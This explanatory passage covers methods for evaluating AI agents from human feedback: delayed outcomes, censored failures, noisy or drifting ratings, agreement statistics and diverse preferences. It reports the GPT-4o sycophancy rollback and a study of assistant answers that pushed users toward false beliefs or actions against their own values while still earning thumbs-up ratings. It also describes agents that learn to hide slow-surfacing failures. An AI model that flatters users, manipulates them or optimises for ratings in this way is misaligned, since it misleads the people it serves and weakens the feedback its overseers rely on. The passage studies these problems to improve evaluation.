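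Training on more foresight judgements did not work. The same small model got 39 percent of traps right when trained on a leading model's preferences, because it learned that model's mistake, and 61 percent when trained on replay results. Under a different set of rules, the best replay-trained judge fell to 59 percent on traps, so some of what it had learned applied only to the original game.

Better judgements did not reliably produce better agents. With 80 turns left, an agent rewarded by the replay-trained judge improved by 8.9 points, against 5.0 for one rewarded by the final score. Over the full 120 turns, however, the agent trained on the judge alone finished with 21.3 points, against 23.3 for the one trained on the visible score and 23.4 for the best combination of rewards. One possible reason is that the judge could hardly tell positions apart in the opening turns. Another is that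 the replays measure a position's worth when the built-in players take over, which may differ from its worth to the agent.

Replays require a world that an evaluator can save and restart, so they can't be done in a real town. Recorded events can sometimes be used instead. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) replays weeks of real news, market prices and social-media posts on a simulated clock. An agent sees only what was public at each moment, and the researchers score its alerts and forecasts against what happened next. This works because nothing the agent does changes the recording. Weather records could likewise show whether a parcel left in a porch on a given night would have got wet, but not whether the customer would have come home early if someone had sent them a message.

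### Ratings from people using the system

Companies that run chatbots have millions of immediate judgements and far fewer later ones. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users by flattering them, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

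Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the GPT-4o update gave no warning, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the favourable user results, a decision it later called wrong. In its first post on the withdrawal, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

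Delayed consequences are only part of the explanation, since OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of completing the release. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. The update also combined several changes, so it is hard to say how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Still, a small group of careful testers disagreed with a foresight measure, and the measure was wrong despite having more data behind it.

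Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for the same pattern in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025, and had a language model flag those that might lead users to false beliefs, to moral judgements that were not their own, or to actions at odds with their values, such as sending a partner a message that the assistant wrote. Users gave a thumbs-up to each of the three kinds more often than to the average conversation.

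The researchers also flagged conversations in which the user appeared to have acted on the advice or adopted beliefs from it. Ratings were well below average when the harm came from an action or a moral judgement taken from the assistant. Some people who had sent messages written by the assistant made comments like "it wasn't me". Ratings stayed above average when the harm was a false belief. Most of those users still held the belief and so didn't know that anything had gone wrong, which means that waiting helps only if the person eventually notices the consequence.

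The reversal is weaker evidence than it appears. The high and low ratings come from different conversations, so they do not show users changing their minds. The researchers also used expressions of regret as one sign that someone had acted, and conversations chosen because they contain regret will naturally have lower ratings. Anthropic adds that people are more likely to rate conversations that stand out, so the sample probably contains too many unusually good and unusually bad ones.

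A better design is to ask the same person about the same answer twice. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that does this in four steps:

1. When someone talks to a chatbot about one of nine topics, such as travel or shopping, a pop-up asks them to rate the answer.
2. The extension then watches the person's email for a message on the same topic, such as a booking confirmation.
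3. If the words in the message overlap enough with the conversation, the extension shows the original exchange again and asks whether the person would now rate it differently.
4. It also asks permission to share the browsing history from the time between the two ratings, which helps to explain any change.

Recording the first rating at the time matters because people who know the outcome may misremember what they thought before. But the trigger for a follow-up is crude, because it requires the words shared by the conversation and the email to be more than half of all the distinct words in the two texts. If a conversation has 300 distinct words and a confirmation email has 100, the overlap is at most a third, even if every word of the email appears in the conversation. Follow-ups are therefore more likely after short conversations and long emails. An email also does not prove that the person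 acted on the advice.

Eight people used the extension for two weeks. They rated 71 of the 182 recorded conversations a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 cases, falling in 32. One participant had told colleagues about a workplace policy the chatbot had described, then learned from one of them that the employer had repealed it. Another raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject.

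The fall in trust had a p-value of 0.045, and the changes in the other four qualities were not significant at the usual 0.05 level. If nothing had really changed, five independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 23 percent of the time. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call the results exploratory, and the study mainly demonstrates a way to collect such data. The method may itself affect the answers. One participant said the repeated questions made them more critical of the chatbot's flattery, so their later ratings partly reflect the survey.

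### Failures that have not surfaced yet

The 111 conversations without a second rating pose a problem that affects any measurement of delayed outcomes. An evaluator who counts only the complaints received so far will count failures that have not yet led to a complaint as successes. Statisticians call cases whose outcome has not yet been observed censored. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if the user voiced it in the same conversation, so their data also omit any regret that came later.

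Censoring favours whichever policy is newer. Suppose that 30 percent of an agent's tasks fail, and that failures take five days on average to surface, with the delays following an exponential distribution. A failure from a days ago has then surfaced with probability 1 − e^(−a/5). If the agent has worked at a steady rate for T days, some tasks are nearly T days old and others have only just finished. Averaging over them gives

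share surfaced = 1 − (m/T) × (1 − e^(−T/m))

where m is the average delay, here five days.

| Days in use | Share of failures surfaced | Failure rate the evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 5% |
| 10 | 57% | 17% |
| 30 | 83% | 25% |

All three rows describe the same agent. A policy in use for two days would seem to fail less than a third as often as an equally bad policy in use for ten. A new policy could even look better than an old one when it is worse. An old policy that fails 20 percent of the time has an observed failure rate of 11 percent after ten days, while a new one that fails 30 percent of the time has an observed rate of 5 percent after two.

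Dividing the visible failure rate by the share of failures that should have surfaced corrects for the delay. This gives 17.0 ÷ 0.568 = 30 percent for the ten-day policy and 5.3 ÷ 0.176 = 30 percent for the two-day policy. The correction also makes the estimates less precise. At 100 tasks a day, the standard error is about 2 percentage points for the ten-day policy and about 9 for the two-day policy, because the second estimate rests on only ten or eleven visible failures.

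The correction assumes that the evaluator knows how long failures take to surface and that the delay is the same for both policies. If the new policy's failures take ten days on average because they are subtler, the evaluator would see a failure rate of 2.8 percent after two days and correct it to 16 percent, about half the true rate. An agent that learns from early complaints is likely to change in this way, since it learns to avoid only the failures people notice quickly.

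It also assumes that every failure is eventually reported. If a fifth of customers never report the damage, the corrected rate settles at 24 percent no matter how long the evaluator waits.

Even the average delay is easy to underestimate. Among the failures visible after ten days of use, the average delay is only 2.4 days, because the slower failures have not appeared yet. An evaluator who put 2.4 into the formula would correct 17 percent to 22 percent, which is still too low. The delay should come from old tasks that somebody has followed for several weeks.

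A simpler check needs no estimate of the delay. The evaluator counts only tasks that are at least a day old, and only failures that surfaced within a day of the task. Both policies then have a failure rate of 5.4 percent, which correctly suggests that they are equally bad. The comparison ignores slower failures, so it still relies on the two policies having the same mix of quick and slow failures.

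### The objection from luck

Judging in hindsight can be unfair because it seems to reward luck when outcomes depend partly on chance. For example, a robot that carelessly leaves a parcel in an exposed porch gets credit if the night is dry, while a robot that makes a sensible choice gets blamed if there is a freak storm.

The objection is correct for a single delivery. In the earlier example, the porch is worth 0 on average and the neighbour 0.5, yet the porch turns out better in 80 percent of deliveries. Chance matters much less over many deliveries. In 100 deliveries, the porch comes out ahead only if rain soaks fewer than ten parcels, and the chance of that is about 0.2 percent.

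Both experiments that relied on later outcomes averaged in this way. Liang and colleagues define hindsight value as an average over possible outcomes, and approximate it in training by sampling a new outcome for each interaction. The Freeciv researchers replayed each position several times and discarded pairs that were too close to call. Without a simulator, the average has to come from many real tasks, and sometimes from many separate runs as well. Jin and colleagues found that differences between repeated runs of the same agent were the largest source of variation in every task. Some of these differences came from habits, such as an agent repeatedly sleeping for too long during one run, and a single long run cannot average out a habit that lasts throughout it.

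Averaging does not work for rare disasters. If a policy injures someone once in 1,000 deliveries, there is about a 90 percent chance that 100 deliveries will pass without an injury, and a hindsight judgement of those 100 would find no fault. The evaluator therefore has to judge the risk the robot took, using what was knowable at the time. This is a foresight judgement, so it is open to all the errors described above.

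Past outcomes can make that judgement less of a guess. Suppose the robot's sensor recorded a hard jolt in 200 of 2,000 old deliveries, and customers later reported breakages in 30 of those 200 and in 9 of the other 1,800. The breakage rate was therefore 15 percent after a hard jolt and 0.5 percent otherwise. If a new policy causes hard jolts in 2 percent of its deliveries, the evaluator can predict on the first day that about 0.8 percent of deliveries will result in breakages, compared with 1.95 percent under the old policy. The prediction holds only while jolts remain the main cause of damage. A robot trained to avoid jolts might start leaving parcels in the rain, which the sensor would not record.

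## Random error and inconsistency in human judgements

Even a judge who knows how a delivery turned out may give it 6 out of 10 on Monday and 8 on Thursday, while another judge gives it 4 on both days. Some of these differences are random error, meaning chance mistakes such as a slip of the finger or a lapse of attention, which average out over many repetitions. Others are inconsistency, meaning systematic differences in how people judge the same behaviour at different times or in how different people judge it.

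To separate the two, an evaluator can have people repeat a judgement many times and check whether the discrepancy shrinks. A simple model of a rating is

rating = quality + bias + chance

If the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n ratings is off by the judge's bias plus a random error of about σ/√n. Suppose a judge at the end of a long shift marks deliveries 0.8 points too low, and each rating also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1.5. Averaging nine ratings reduces the random error to about 0.5, and averaging 225 reduces it to about 0.1, but the bias stays at 0.8 however many ratings the tired judge gives.

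The repetitions have to vary the factor that the evaluator suspects of affecting the judgements. In this example, 225 ratings would give a precise but wrong average, and nobody would notice unless the judge also rated the deliveries on a fresh morning. Repeating a judgement within one session shows how large the random error is. If the judge contradicts their own answers more often a week later, the extra disagreement is drift. If two judges contradict each other more often than they contradict themselves, the extra disagreement comes from differences between them.

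### Flipped answers

The simplest model of random error in comparisons assumes that a judge gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability ε, whatever the pair. If one version of an agent is really better in a share p of the pairs, then

measured share = p × (1 − ε) + (1 − p) × ε

Suppose the new version of the delivery robot is better in 70 percent of pairs, and judges flip 20 percent of their answers. They will then prefer the new version in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 percent of pairs. Flipping a fraction ε of the answers multiplies the lead over an even split by 1 − 2ε, which is 0.6 here, so the lead falls from 20 points to 12.

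The evaluator can reverse the effect by computing (measured share − ε) ÷ (1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate. Here that gives (0.62 − 0.2) ÷ 0.6 = 70 percent. The evaluator needs to know the error rate, since assuming 10 percent flips instead of 20 would give 65 percent.

The smaller lead also takes more comparisons to detect. If a fraction ε of judgements is flipped at random, the number needed is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − 2ε)², or about 2.8 when ε is 20 percent. A share of 70 percent differs from an even split at the 5 percent significance level after about 24 comparisons, while the 62 percent share that remains after the flips needs about 67.

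Random errors that flip judgements at a fixed rate below one half never reverse a ranking, so an evaluator who collects enough comparisons will eventually identify the better version. More comparisons no longer guarantee the right verdict if judges err more often in favour of one version, as they do when an agent learns to make bad work look good.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (*RIME*, 2024) measured how flips affect learning. They had a program compare clips of simulated robots using the task's known reward, then reversed a chosen share of its answers. The table shows how well the resulting agents did at pressing a button with a robot arm and at walking.

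| Flipped answers | Button, 10,000 answers | Button, 20,000 answers | Walking, 500 answers | Walking, 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% success | – | return 909 | – |
| 20% | 92.2% success | 93.4% success | return 806 | return 894 |
| 30% | 38.8% success | 80.0% success | return 493 | return 741 |

When 30 percent of answers were flipped, doubling the number of answers recovered most of the loss, but did not quite restore the agents' performance at 20 percent with the original number. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since going from 20 to 30 percent flips requires 2.25 times as many comparisons. The match is only rough because the formula is for estimating a share, while the agents were learning a task. Results also varied widely between the five runs behind each figure.

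Human answers fit the flip model less well. Cheng and colleagues asked five students who knew nothing about robotics to train a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, using 100 comparisons. Nearly 40 percent of their answers contradicted a reward formula that experts had written. If these had been random flips, the 100 answers would have carried about as much information as four correct ones, since (1 − 2 × 0.4)² = 0.04. Yet the agent learned to do several backflips in a row. RIME is designed to cope with wrong answers, which probably helped, but the result also suggests that many of the students' "errors" were not random.

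People whose judgements look like errors may have a different idea of good behaviour, such as what makes a good backflip. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a study in which five volunteers compared robot clips with each clip's return displayed above it. When a pair was hard to call, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return, because movement that scores well can look clumsy or indirect to a person. These choices count as mistakes if return is the standard, but if the volunteers' own judgement is the standard, the return ranked the clips wrongly.

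### Close calls

People seldom make mistakes at the same rate on every pair of clips. Almost anyone can tell a clean delivery from a crash, but two clean deliveries are hard to rank. The Bradley-Terry model from 1952, the formula introduced earlier for people's choices between clips, describes this pattern. Its prediction depends only on the difference between the clips' total rewards.

| Difference between the clips' totals | Chance of choosing the better clip | Chance of choosing the worse clip |
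|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 2% |

Progress therefore becomes harder to measure as versions of an agent get closer in quality. When the difference is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. Under the model, a judge's inconsistency is also informative, because a pair that splits 73 to 27 over many repetitions differs by about one point.

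An evaluator can check the model by grouping pairs by the difference between their known rewards. *CLARIFY* (2025) did this with 1.5-second robot clips and collected 20 answers for each size of difference. Its labellers were the paper's authors, who knew the tasks well, so their error rates would be a poor guide to those of ordinary judges.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependants. Each session contained 60 comparisons, with up to three days between sessions. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the side of the screen each patient appeared on so that people would not recognise the repeats.

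The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their own usual answer about 6 to 20 percent of the time. They were most consistent on two easy pairs, in which seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were more mixed, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Instability among all 1,410 participants may well be higher, since those who kept returning and passed the attention checks were probably more careful than the rest.

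Repeating a question also gives an estimate of ε. If a judge flips each answer independently, two answers to the same question match when both are right or both are wrong:

repeat agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

If each judgement independently has a 20 percent chance of being flipped, two judgements of the same pair agree 0.64 + 0.04 = 68 percent of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the same rate for people comparing two chatbot answers, only one of which used personal information about the participant. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51.

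Participants repeated their first preference for 73.9 percent of the 46 pairs where they had called one answer "much better", and for 58.6 percent of the 29 pairs where they had called it "slightly better". This also fits the idea that close calls are noisier, though the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a failure to repeat, so some of the 32 percent of preferences that were not repeated came from people who had become undecided.

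The researchers responded by testing their automatic predictor of people's preferences only on strong preferences, and it was right 72.8 percent of the time. That figure doesn't measure its accuracy on slight preferences, yet an evaluator would most want a reliable answer when people only slightly prefer a system.

### How much one label is worth

Live feedback raises the same question for single actions. If a trainer has marked an action "right" three times and "wrong" once, how likely is it that the action is right? A method called policy shaping answers with a consistency parameter C, the probability that any one label is correct. Zhang and colleagues give its formula as

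P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. A trainer with C = 0.5 answers at random, and one with C = 1 never makes a mistake. In the flip model, C is 1 − ε.

The formula follows from the odds that the action is right. Before any feedback, these odds are even. Each "right" label multiplies them by C ÷ (1 − C), and each "wrong" label divides them by the same number, which is 4 when C = 0.8.

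| Δ | C = 0.5 | C = 0.6 | C = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | 50% | 69% | 94% |
| 3 | 50% | 77% | 98% |

Only the difference between the numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels matters, so one "right" label is worth as much as ten "right" and nine "wrong". A wrong value for C, the assumed probability that a label is correct, can do serious harm. At C = 1, ten "right" labels against nine "wrong" would make the agent certain that the action is right, even though the conflicting labels prove that the trainer makes mistakes.

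Griffith and colleagues introduced this method in 2013. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) reports that it outperformed other methods when a program supplied the feedback, and that later work confirmed its usefulness with human trainers.

The formula assumes that each label is an independent attempt at the truth. Repeated labels reduce random error, but they make the evaluator more confident in systematic errors. In the dog experiments, many people praised any step on the path, including steps away from the house. If a trainer with that habit marks such a step "right" ten times, the formula with C = 0.8 gives odds of more than a million to one that the step is right.

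### Late presses that look like mistakes

A trainer who never makes a mistake can still appear to have a low C if the algorithm matches their key presses to the wrong actions. The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues ran on their robot always matched a press to what the robot had been doing about 0.2 seconds earlier. If a trainer took half a second to react, the algorithm would have credited an action about 0.3 seconds after the one they meant, nine decisions later.

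Suppose a robot alternates between one second of good driving and one second of bad driving, and the trainer always presses the correct key. If each press is credited to driving 0.3 seconds later than the driving the trainer was judging, 30 percent of the presses are credited to driving of the opposite kind. An evaluator who compared the labels with a careful review of the recording would estimate C at 0.7. If the robot switched every ten seconds, the estimate for the same trainer would be 0.97. The apparent error rate therefore depends partly on how quickly the agent's behaviour changes.

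The evaluator can test whether lateness caused the errors by moving all the presses earlier in steps of a tenth of a second and comparing them with the recording each time. If it did, agreement should rise to a clear peak and then fall. Slips of the finger stay wrong at every shift. The trainer's delay varies from press to press, so real data would show a lower, broader peak than this example.

Feedback assigned to the wrong action averages out, like random error, only if the neighbouring actions vary. If a robot always brakes before it turns, those actions do not vary, so the error does not average out.

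### One step, opposite ratings

The advantage function, described earlier, implies that trainers judge an action against the agent's usual behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square on a grid as quickly as possible without crossing the green squares.

The experimenters told each participant that earlier training had made their dog "bad", "alright" or "good", and showed examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares to the goal. An alright dog avoided the green but took a detour, left and then up. A good dog took the shortest path that avoided the green.

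The dog then ran three episodes from the same starting point. After every step, the participant moved a slider that ranged from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to treats. The researchers coded the responses from −50 to +50, with zero for doing nothing.

The researchers scripted all of the dog's behaviour. In the first two episodes it acted as its label described, and in the third it always took the alright route. The researchers compared ratings of the third episode's first step, which was identical for everyone.

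| Dog's behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean rating of the identical step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

Participants tended to reward the step when the dog had been bad and punish it when the dog had been alright or good. The researchers first tested whether each group's ratings were centred on zero, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the ratings by absolute size and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative ones. The results were Z = 1.71 for bad dogs (p < 0.05), −3.15 for alright dogs (p < 0.01) and −2.33 for good dogs (p < 0.05).

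The groups' ratings differed (p < 0.01) on a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the ratings together and measures whether the groups' ranks differ by more than expected by chance. Pairwise comparisons, corrected for the number of comparisons, showed that the bad-dog group differed from each of the others (p < 0.01 for both). The alright and good groups did not differ reliably.

The evidence that history changes the rating is strong, because the bad and alright groups differ by 28 points. The evidence that people actively reward the step after bad behaviour is weaker, because the test was one-sided, so it checked only for a positive result. In a two-sided test, a Z of 1.71 would not be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

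The results also differ from the advantage function in one respect. An alright dog that takes its usual route is doing as well as usual, so its advantage is zero, yet that group gave the lowest ratings. The participants may have expected the dog to improve and punished it when it did not. Participants had both the dog's behaviour and its label to go on, so it is also unclear how much each contributed to the effect.

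Repeating this experiment with a thousand people would measure the gap more precisely but would not close it, so the gap is inconsistency, not random error. The bias favours agents that used to perform badly. For example, a new version of the delivery robot that drives no better than a rival could earn higher marks because the trainer remembers its predecessor driving worse.

Judges may rate an agent's behaviour relative to what they have already seen. An evaluator can avoid this by using judges who have never seen the agent's earlier behaviour and by shuffling the recordings. If a judge always watches a poor policy just before a mediocre one, the mediocre one looks better by comparison. Showing two recordings side by side gives each judge a standard of comparison that the evaluator controls.

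MacGlashan and colleagues also showed how an agent can go wrong by treating changing praise as a fixed rating. They used TAMER to teach a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, with many quick rewards, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. That was much weaker feedback than the earlier burst, so the robot lowered its estimate of how much the trainer liked staying still and drove forward. An evaluator who averaged all the feedback for staying still would make the same error.

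### Judges whose standards move

When feedback tapers off during training, the agent may have improved or the trainer may have tired. The dog experiment separates these explanations better than the earlier studies that found this tapering, because every participant had watched two episodes before the critical step. Tiredness could have made their ratings smaller, but it would not easily explain why one group rewarded the step and the others punished it.

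The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift, a gradual change in a judge's standard, among the common faults in preference data. It recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. In a calibration task, judges rate the same fixed recordings from time to time, so any change in the ratings must come from the judges.

Suppose a judge gives the old version of the delivery robot an average of 7.0 in March and the new version 6.5 in June. The judge also rated the same 20 fixed recordings both times, and their average fell from 6.8 to 5.9. The old version was 0.2 above the fixed recordings and the new one is 0.6 above them, so the new version is probably better despite its lower score. This correction assumes that the judge has become stricter about everything to the same degree. It can mislead if the judge has grown tired of one particular fault and marks down only the recordings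 that contain it.

As with takeovers, evaluators can sometimes avoid the correction by having judges rate both versions in the same sessions, in random order. This is impossible when the old version was rated years ago and nobody kept the recordings.

Some drift is a real change of mind. For each participant and session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model of how the person weighed the patients' characteristics. They then compared the choices that two sessions' models would make on 10,000 random pairs. The models' choices tended to match less often when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

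The 147 steadiest participants relied more and more on the facts that mattered most to them, perhaps because they were getting tired and taking short cuts, or because they were working out what they really thought. The 153 least steady participants kept using many facts but changed how much weight they gave each one. A model trained on an unstable participant's answers was wrong 16 percentage points more often than one trained on a stable participant's. Models trained on the unstable group's answers also got worse on later questions in three of four tests.

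If judges' answers changed because they were tired, an evaluator should rely on the earlier answers, but if they changed because the judges had thought the matter through, the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which happened from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons. They studied laypeople making hypothetical medical decisions over at most two weeks, so the answers of a professional judging familiar work might change much less, and anyone's might change more over a year.

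### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Some people's answers change because they never had a settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1964 finding that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People often answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets that researchers use to train chatbots. In one, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's greeting in reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model.

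The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to raters having no opinion, and 14 to opinions that raters formed on the spot, such as whether a neutral answer is balanced or evasive. They attributed four to measurement errors, such as a rater misreading the task, and only one to a genuine but unsettled preference. These labels rest on the researchers' reading of the content. They had also selected the cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions do not apply to ratings in general.

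Each cause needs a different remedy. Averaging many ratings of a greeting produces a precise number that means very little, so the evaluator would do better to drop the question or offer a "no opinion" button. An opinion formed on the spot can still be informative. If someone prefers one answer in 75 percent of repetitions, they have a weak preference, which the Bradley-Terry model represents well.

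The same problem could easily affect a judge who rates single minutes of a robot's driving, because most minutes are uneventful and the judge still has to score them.

The second collection, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful various requests to a chatbot are. In 281 cases, the same person rated two differently worded requests with the same meaning. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of these cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

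Ghafouri and colleagues also split the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half. The more consistent half rated the requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. If inconsistency were only random error, the two averages should have been about the same. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of requests.

The scale may explain part of this gap, because a rater who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to vary and will seem consistent. Still, keeping or dropping the inconsistent raters changes the verdict here, so evaluators cannot assume that such raters add only harmless noise.

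People are more consistent in some kinds of judgement than in others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale, and later rated 24 pairs again with the order reversed. They gave the same rating to 16 pairs for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating changed by more than one point. Similarity is closer to a matter of fact than preference is, which probably makes it easier to judge consistently.

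### Agreement beyond chance

Trainers also differ in how they use feedback. Zhang and colleagues describe some who reward good actions and ignore bad ones, others who punish bad actions and ignore good ones, and others who hardly respond at all. An agent that acts correctly on 80 of 100 steps would get +80 from a trainer who only rewards and −20 from one who only punishes. An agent that acts correctly on 60 steps would get +60 from the first trainer, so it would outscore the better agent if the second trainer graded the better agent. Scores can be safely compared only if the same people rate every policy or the evaluator first adjusts for each person's habits.

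To find out whether judges share a standard, evaluators usually have several of them judge the same cases and report how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead, because two judges who approve of nearly everything will agree often without paying attention. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one approves. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

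Suppose two judges each approve 70 of 100 deliveries and agree on 80.

| | Judge B approves | Judge B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A approves | 60 | 10 |
| Judge A rejects | 10 | 20 |

If their verdicts were unrelated, both would approve 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of deliveries and both would reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 58 percent, and κ = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52, which means the judges' agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect.

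Kappa depends on how good the agent is. If each judge approves half of the deliveries and they agree on 80 percent, kappa is 0.60. If each approves 90 percent and they still agree on 80 percent, they never reject the same delivery, chance agreement is 82 percent, and kappa falls to −0.11. As the agent improves, judges see fewer failures, so kappa can fall during training even if the judges become no more careless. Evaluators should report kappa with the approval rates, and some also include known failures in the sample.

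Agreement between human judges varies widely across recent studies. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked pairs of people whether chatbot answers broke a specific rule, and the pairs agreed on 88.9 percent of 90 cases, with a kappa of 0.76. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people sorted texts into categories. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but also handles more than two judges and missing ratings. Alpha averaged 0.61 in the seven studies with higher agreement and 0.28 in the other seven.

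The table puts these beside two other results. The corrected figures marked "about" assume that choices split evenly between the two options.

| What people judged | Who had to agree | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer broke a stated rule (*EUDAIMONIA*) | Two people | 88.9% | 0.76 |
| Categories of text, seven clearer studies (*Observational Equivalence*) | Several people | – | 0.61 |
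| Categories of text, seven less clear studies (*Observational Equivalence*) | Several people | – | 0.28 |
| Which professional file was better (GDPval) | Two experts | 71% | about 0.42 |
| Which chatbot answer they preferred (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | One person, three days apart | 68.0% | about 0.36 |

People agreed most when the question had a stated rule to apply. The rows come from different tasks and people, so they cannot show that the form of the question caused the difference. The last row is the most worrying for an evaluator because it compares a person's answers with their own earlier ones. Even after training in a shared standard, two such people would not agree with each other much more often than each agrees with themselves.

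### When people want different things

Evaluators often treat the majority's judgement as correct and count other answers as mistakes. This makes sense if each question has one right answer that judges sometimes miss, but not if judges want different things. In that case, adding judges only makes the evaluator more certain of what the majority prefers.

Suppose 60 of 100 customers want their parcels as early as possible, and 40 want a robot that drives gently past their children. If they compare a fast delivery with a gentle one, 60 will choose the fast one and 40 the gentle one. We would expect the same split if all 100 preferred the fast delivery but each answer had a 40 percent chance of being reversed at random. In both cases, two customers picked at random agree 52 percent of the time, so we can't tell the cases apart by measuring agreement between people.

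Asking everyone the same question again can help distinguish random error from real disagreement. Suppose 60 percent of customers choose one answer and 40 percent choose the other. If they all want the same thing but each errs at random 40 percent of the time, each customer will repeat their own answer only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time. If the customers really want different things and answer carefully, nearly all of them will repeat their answer.

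Real judges usually have some of both. If people repeat their own answers with probability a, and two people share the same underlying preference on a share s of the pairs, then

agreement between people = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − a)

If people agree with themselves 68 percent of the time (a = 0.68) and with each other 56 percent of the time, s = (0.56 − 0.32) ÷ (0.68 − 0.32) = 0.67. Two people then want the same thing in about two thirds of cases, and random error hides some of that agreement. If they also agreed with each other 68 percent of the time, s would be 1 and all the disagreement would be error. Both figures must come from the same material, and the calculation assumes that nobody's preferences changed between the two sessions.

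*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* cannot supply both figures, because each participant judged answers to their own questions, but it shows how an average can hide differences. When the chatbot had ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer that used their personal information in 38.7 percent of cases, preferred the answer that did not in 41.9 percent, and saw no difference in the rest. From these averages, an evaluator would conclude that personal information makes almost no difference, yet in some cases people strongly preferred the answer without it. A system that used the information only when people preferred it would do better than one that always or never used it.

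An average can also select a policy that treats a large minority badly. Suppose the two groups of customers rate three delivery policies as follows.

| Policy | Customers who want speed (60%) | Customers who want gentle driving (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 9 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Gentle | 3 | 8 | 5.0 |
| In between | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Fast for one group, gentle for the other | 9 | 8 | 8.6 |

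If the evaluator can choose only one policy, choosing by average rating selects the fast one, which 40 percent of customers rate at 2. Many people would prefer the policy in between, whose average is only 0.2 lower. With two policies, every group gets roughly what it wants.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding such groups from a few recordings that each user marks as good or bad. The method starts with a set number of groups, each with its own estimated reward function. It then repeatedly assigns each user to the group whose reward function best explains their labels, and refits each group's reward function to its members' labels.

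Suppose someone has given five labels, and the speed group's reward function gives each label a probability of 0.8, while the gentle group's gives each 0.4. The probability of all five labels is then 0.8⁵ = 0.33 under the speed group's function and 0.4⁵ = 0.01 under the gentle group's. If the groups are equally common, this person belongs to the speed group with a probability of about 97 percent. A single mistaken label would not change the assignment, and pooling many people's labels within each group reduces random error further.

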